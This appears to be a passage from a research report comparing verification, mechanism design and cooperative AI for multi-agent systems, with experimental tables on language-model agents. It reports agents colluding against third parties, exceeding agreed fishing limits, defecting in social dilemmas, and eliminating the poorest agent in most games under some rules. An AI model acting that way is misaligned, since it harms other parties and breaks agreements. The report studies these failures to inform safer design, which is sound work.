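An improvement for the players can also harm everybody else. If the two hospital suppliers could sign a binding contract to quote the high price, each would earn 3 a week instead of 2. This would be a safe Pareto improvement for them, but the hospital would pay more. Dafoe and colleagues list collusion among the possible downsides of cooperative AI and warn that some cooperative capabilities are closely related to coercive ones.

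Players may also disagree about which improvement to adopt, which creates another equilibrium selection problem. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested several methods on 350,000 random two-player games. Allowing payments between the players made improvements more common and larger, but tended to make bargaining over them harder.

### Agents that care about the total

Safe Pareto improvements leave the players' own goals unchanged. *Mechanism Design Is Not Enough* (Huang, Tharas and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should change those goals as well, because no realistic set of rules can make self-interested agents fully efficient.

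Their argument comes from the economics of incomplete contracts. Suppose two firms assign AI agents to write software together. A contract can require both agents to contribute, but it can't require high effort if nobody can measure it. Both agents may then contribute as little as the contract allows. More generally, a contract must apply the same rule in all situations it can't distinguish, even if the best action differs between them.

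Let $W^*(\omega)$ be the highest possible total payoff in situation $\omega$, and let $\overline{W}(M, \omega)$ be the total at the best equilibrium among self-interested agents under the rules $M$. Huang and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta(M) = \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[W^*(\omega) - \overline{W}(M,\omega)\big] > 0 \quad \text{for all the rules they consider.}$$

The proof is short because it assumes most of the conclusion. It requires that, under all these rules, there is a positive probability that no efficient outcome is an equilibrium. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption fails when contracts can cover everything relevant, or when unlimited payments can depend on the right outcome. It seems reasonable for hidden effort, but much less so for the fund, where the AI can count every payment.

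Their remedy is *prosocial* agents, which value the total payoff $W$ as well as their own:

$$V_i = u_i + \lambda W, \qquad \lambda \geq 0.$$

When $\lambda$ is large enough, an efficient outcome becomes an equilibrium in the social dilemmas they study. They suggest that designers calculate the lowest $\lambda$ a situation requires, but a guarantee that covers every equilibrium may require a much higher value. In the earlier example of two AI agents that share a computer, each gets 4 if both respect the usage limit and 2 if both ignore it. If only one ignores it, that agent gets 5 and the other gets 0.

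| $\lambda$ | Both respect the limit | Both ignore the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Not an equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Between 1/3 and 2 | Equilibrium | Equilibrium |
| Above 2 | Equilibrium | Not an equilibrium |

At $\lambda = 1$, for example, an agent values mutual respect at 4 + 8 = 12 and being the only one to ignore the limit at 5 + 5 = 10, so mutual respect is stable. But it values mutual violation at 2 + 4 = 6 and being the only one to respect the limit at 0 + 5 = 5, so mutual violation is stable too. A verifier could approve these agents only if $\lambda$ is above 2.

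At the crossing, no value of $\lambda$ is high enough. Two fast drivers get a total of 4, and if one of them slows down, the total falls to 3, so even drivers who cared only about the total would have no reason to slow down alone. Huang and colleagues exclude such cases because their definition of a social dilemma requires that cooperating always raises the total. They also cite an earlier proof that a similar kind of altruism can be harmful in congestion games, which model traffic.

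### How well prosocial agents did

Huang and colleagues tested five language models in 27,000 one-shot games based on Cobben and colleagues' scenarios. They instructed selfish agents to maximise their own payoff and prosocial agents to maximise the group's. In the harder version of each game, the agents also chose between high and low effort, and contracts couldn't detect which they chose. The table gives the percentage of these harder games in which the agents achieved the best total payoff, averaged over the five models.

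| Game and contract | Selfish | No special instruction | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, no contract | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, enforced contract | 39 | 87 | 100 |
| Stag hunt, no contract | 15 | 28 | 100 |
| Stag hunt, enforced contract | 32 | 82 | 98 |

In a *stag hunt*, cooperating is worthwhile only if the other player cooperates too, much as at the crossing. Without hidden effort, the gap between selfish and prosocial agents under enforced contracts shrank to 16 points in both games and was not statistically significant. This supports the claim that contracts fail mainly where what matters can't be observed.

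In another 900 games, agents fished from a shared pond over several months. On average, prosocial agents kept the pond going about four months longer than selfish agents did. Enforced contracts did not increase the total catch, partly because the agents agreed on limits that were too strict and rarely renegotiated them. Even under enforced contracts, selfish agents tried to exceed the limit in 28 percent of rounds.

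The prosocial agents were told to maximise the same total that the experiment measured, so their near-perfect scores mostly show that language models can follow this instruction in simple games. The models' choices without the instruction are more informative. Huang and colleagues estimated $\lambda$ from those choices and found values close to zero for four of the five models. Only GPT-4o, the oldest, was clearly prosocial, with an estimate of about 4.1. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* similarly reports that recent models consistently defect in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not they reason first.

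Prosocial agents are also vulnerable to selfish ones. Huang and colleagues warn that a single defector can cause cooperation to collapse, and suggest that agents check each other's code for prosociality before working together. By contrast, *You Only Align Once* (Hsing, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one aligned agent in a repeated, team-based prisoner's dilemma spread cooperative behaviour to untrained agents just by talking to them. An open system could contain both selfish and aligned agents, so a developer can't assume that cooperation will prevail.

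None of this gives developers a way to make human players prosocial. An AI that tried to raise people's $\lambda$ would be changing what they want, which raises the problems that Carroll and colleagues describe. But if investors used AI assistants to manage their accounts, developers could make those assistants less likely to join a run.

### The same agents under different rules

How agents behave also depends on the rules around them. Chen (2026), in *Institutional Red-Teaming*, measures this by changing one rule at a time while keeping the agents, their objectives and their resources the same.

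In the experiment, three language-model agents hold 12 units between them and have to contribute enough to reach a shared target. If they still fall short after the last round, all remaining agents are eliminated. Chen tested five rules for what happens when they fall short in an earlier round, each in 228 situations that cover every possible division of the units and every target from 1 to 12. Seven models played 33,924 games in total. The table gives the average percentage of agents eliminated for three of them.

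| Who is eliminated after an earlier failure | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 41 | 23 | 0 |
| One agent at random | 16 | 40 | 21 |
| One agent chosen by vote | 18 | 76 | 47 |
| The poorest agent | 48 | 71 | 46 |
| The richest agent | 9 | 37 | 58 |

For each of the seven models, changing only the rule moved this percentage by 22 to 58 points. No rule was safest for every model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro but the most dangerous for four other models, including Claude Haiku 4.5. A developer who replaces the model behind a group of agents therefore has to test the rules again.

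Eliminating the poorest agent was not clearly the safest rule for any model in any situation. Suppose the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10. The two richer agents can reach it without the poorest, so they can contribute nothing at first, let the poorest be eliminated and then contribute. Chen calls this sacrifice stable play. Under this rule, the models eliminated a poorest agent in 30 to 87 percent of games.

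Chen also compared the models with a simulated group that plays the best available equilibrium but makes occasional mistakes. Under the rule against the poorest, all seven models had unsafe results 11 to 67 percentage points more often than this group. A better equilibrium was often available, but the agents didn't choose it. This is good evidence against approving a rule just because one of its equilibria is safe.

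Wording had a large effect too. When the rule named the poorest agent as the one at risk, GPT-5.1 agents eliminated that agent in 81 percent of one-shot games. When the text didn't identify who was at risk, the figure fell to 22 percent, although the payoffs were identical. This casts some doubt on the assumption that agents play isomorphic games alike, but the test isn't clean because the second group also had less information. In repeated games, the agents worked out the hidden rule by watching who was eliminated, and they began targeting the poorest agent again.

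Tests like these can reveal an unsafe equilibrium that agents reach, but they can't rule out others. Chen therefore proposes approving rules only provisionally, for a particular group of agents and a particular use, and monitoring them afterwards.

### Three approaches compared

Developers can combine the approaches. The response game changes if they make investors' AI assistants more cooperative or if the fund's manager changes the cap, so verification should come after those changes.

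| | Verification over equilibria | Mechanism design | Cooperative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What is fixed** | The AI's policy, the players and their payoffs | The players and what they want | Usually the situation the agents face |
| **What is changed** | Nothing, though a failed policy needs replacing | Rules, payments and permissions | The agents' abilities, instructions or goals |
| **What must be known** | Everyone whose choices matter, their options, and their payoffs within a margin | How preferences vary, and what the designer can observe and enforce | How the agents really behave, and for safe Pareto improvements, that they play isomorphic games alike |
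| **What assurance results** | A proof that the specification holds at every equilibrium | A proof about one equilibrium or, with full implementation, about all of them | Mostly test results, and for safe Pareto improvements, a proof that no player does worse than by default |
| **Who the players are** | People, possibly with AI assistants | People or AI agents | Mostly AI agents, sometimes together with people |
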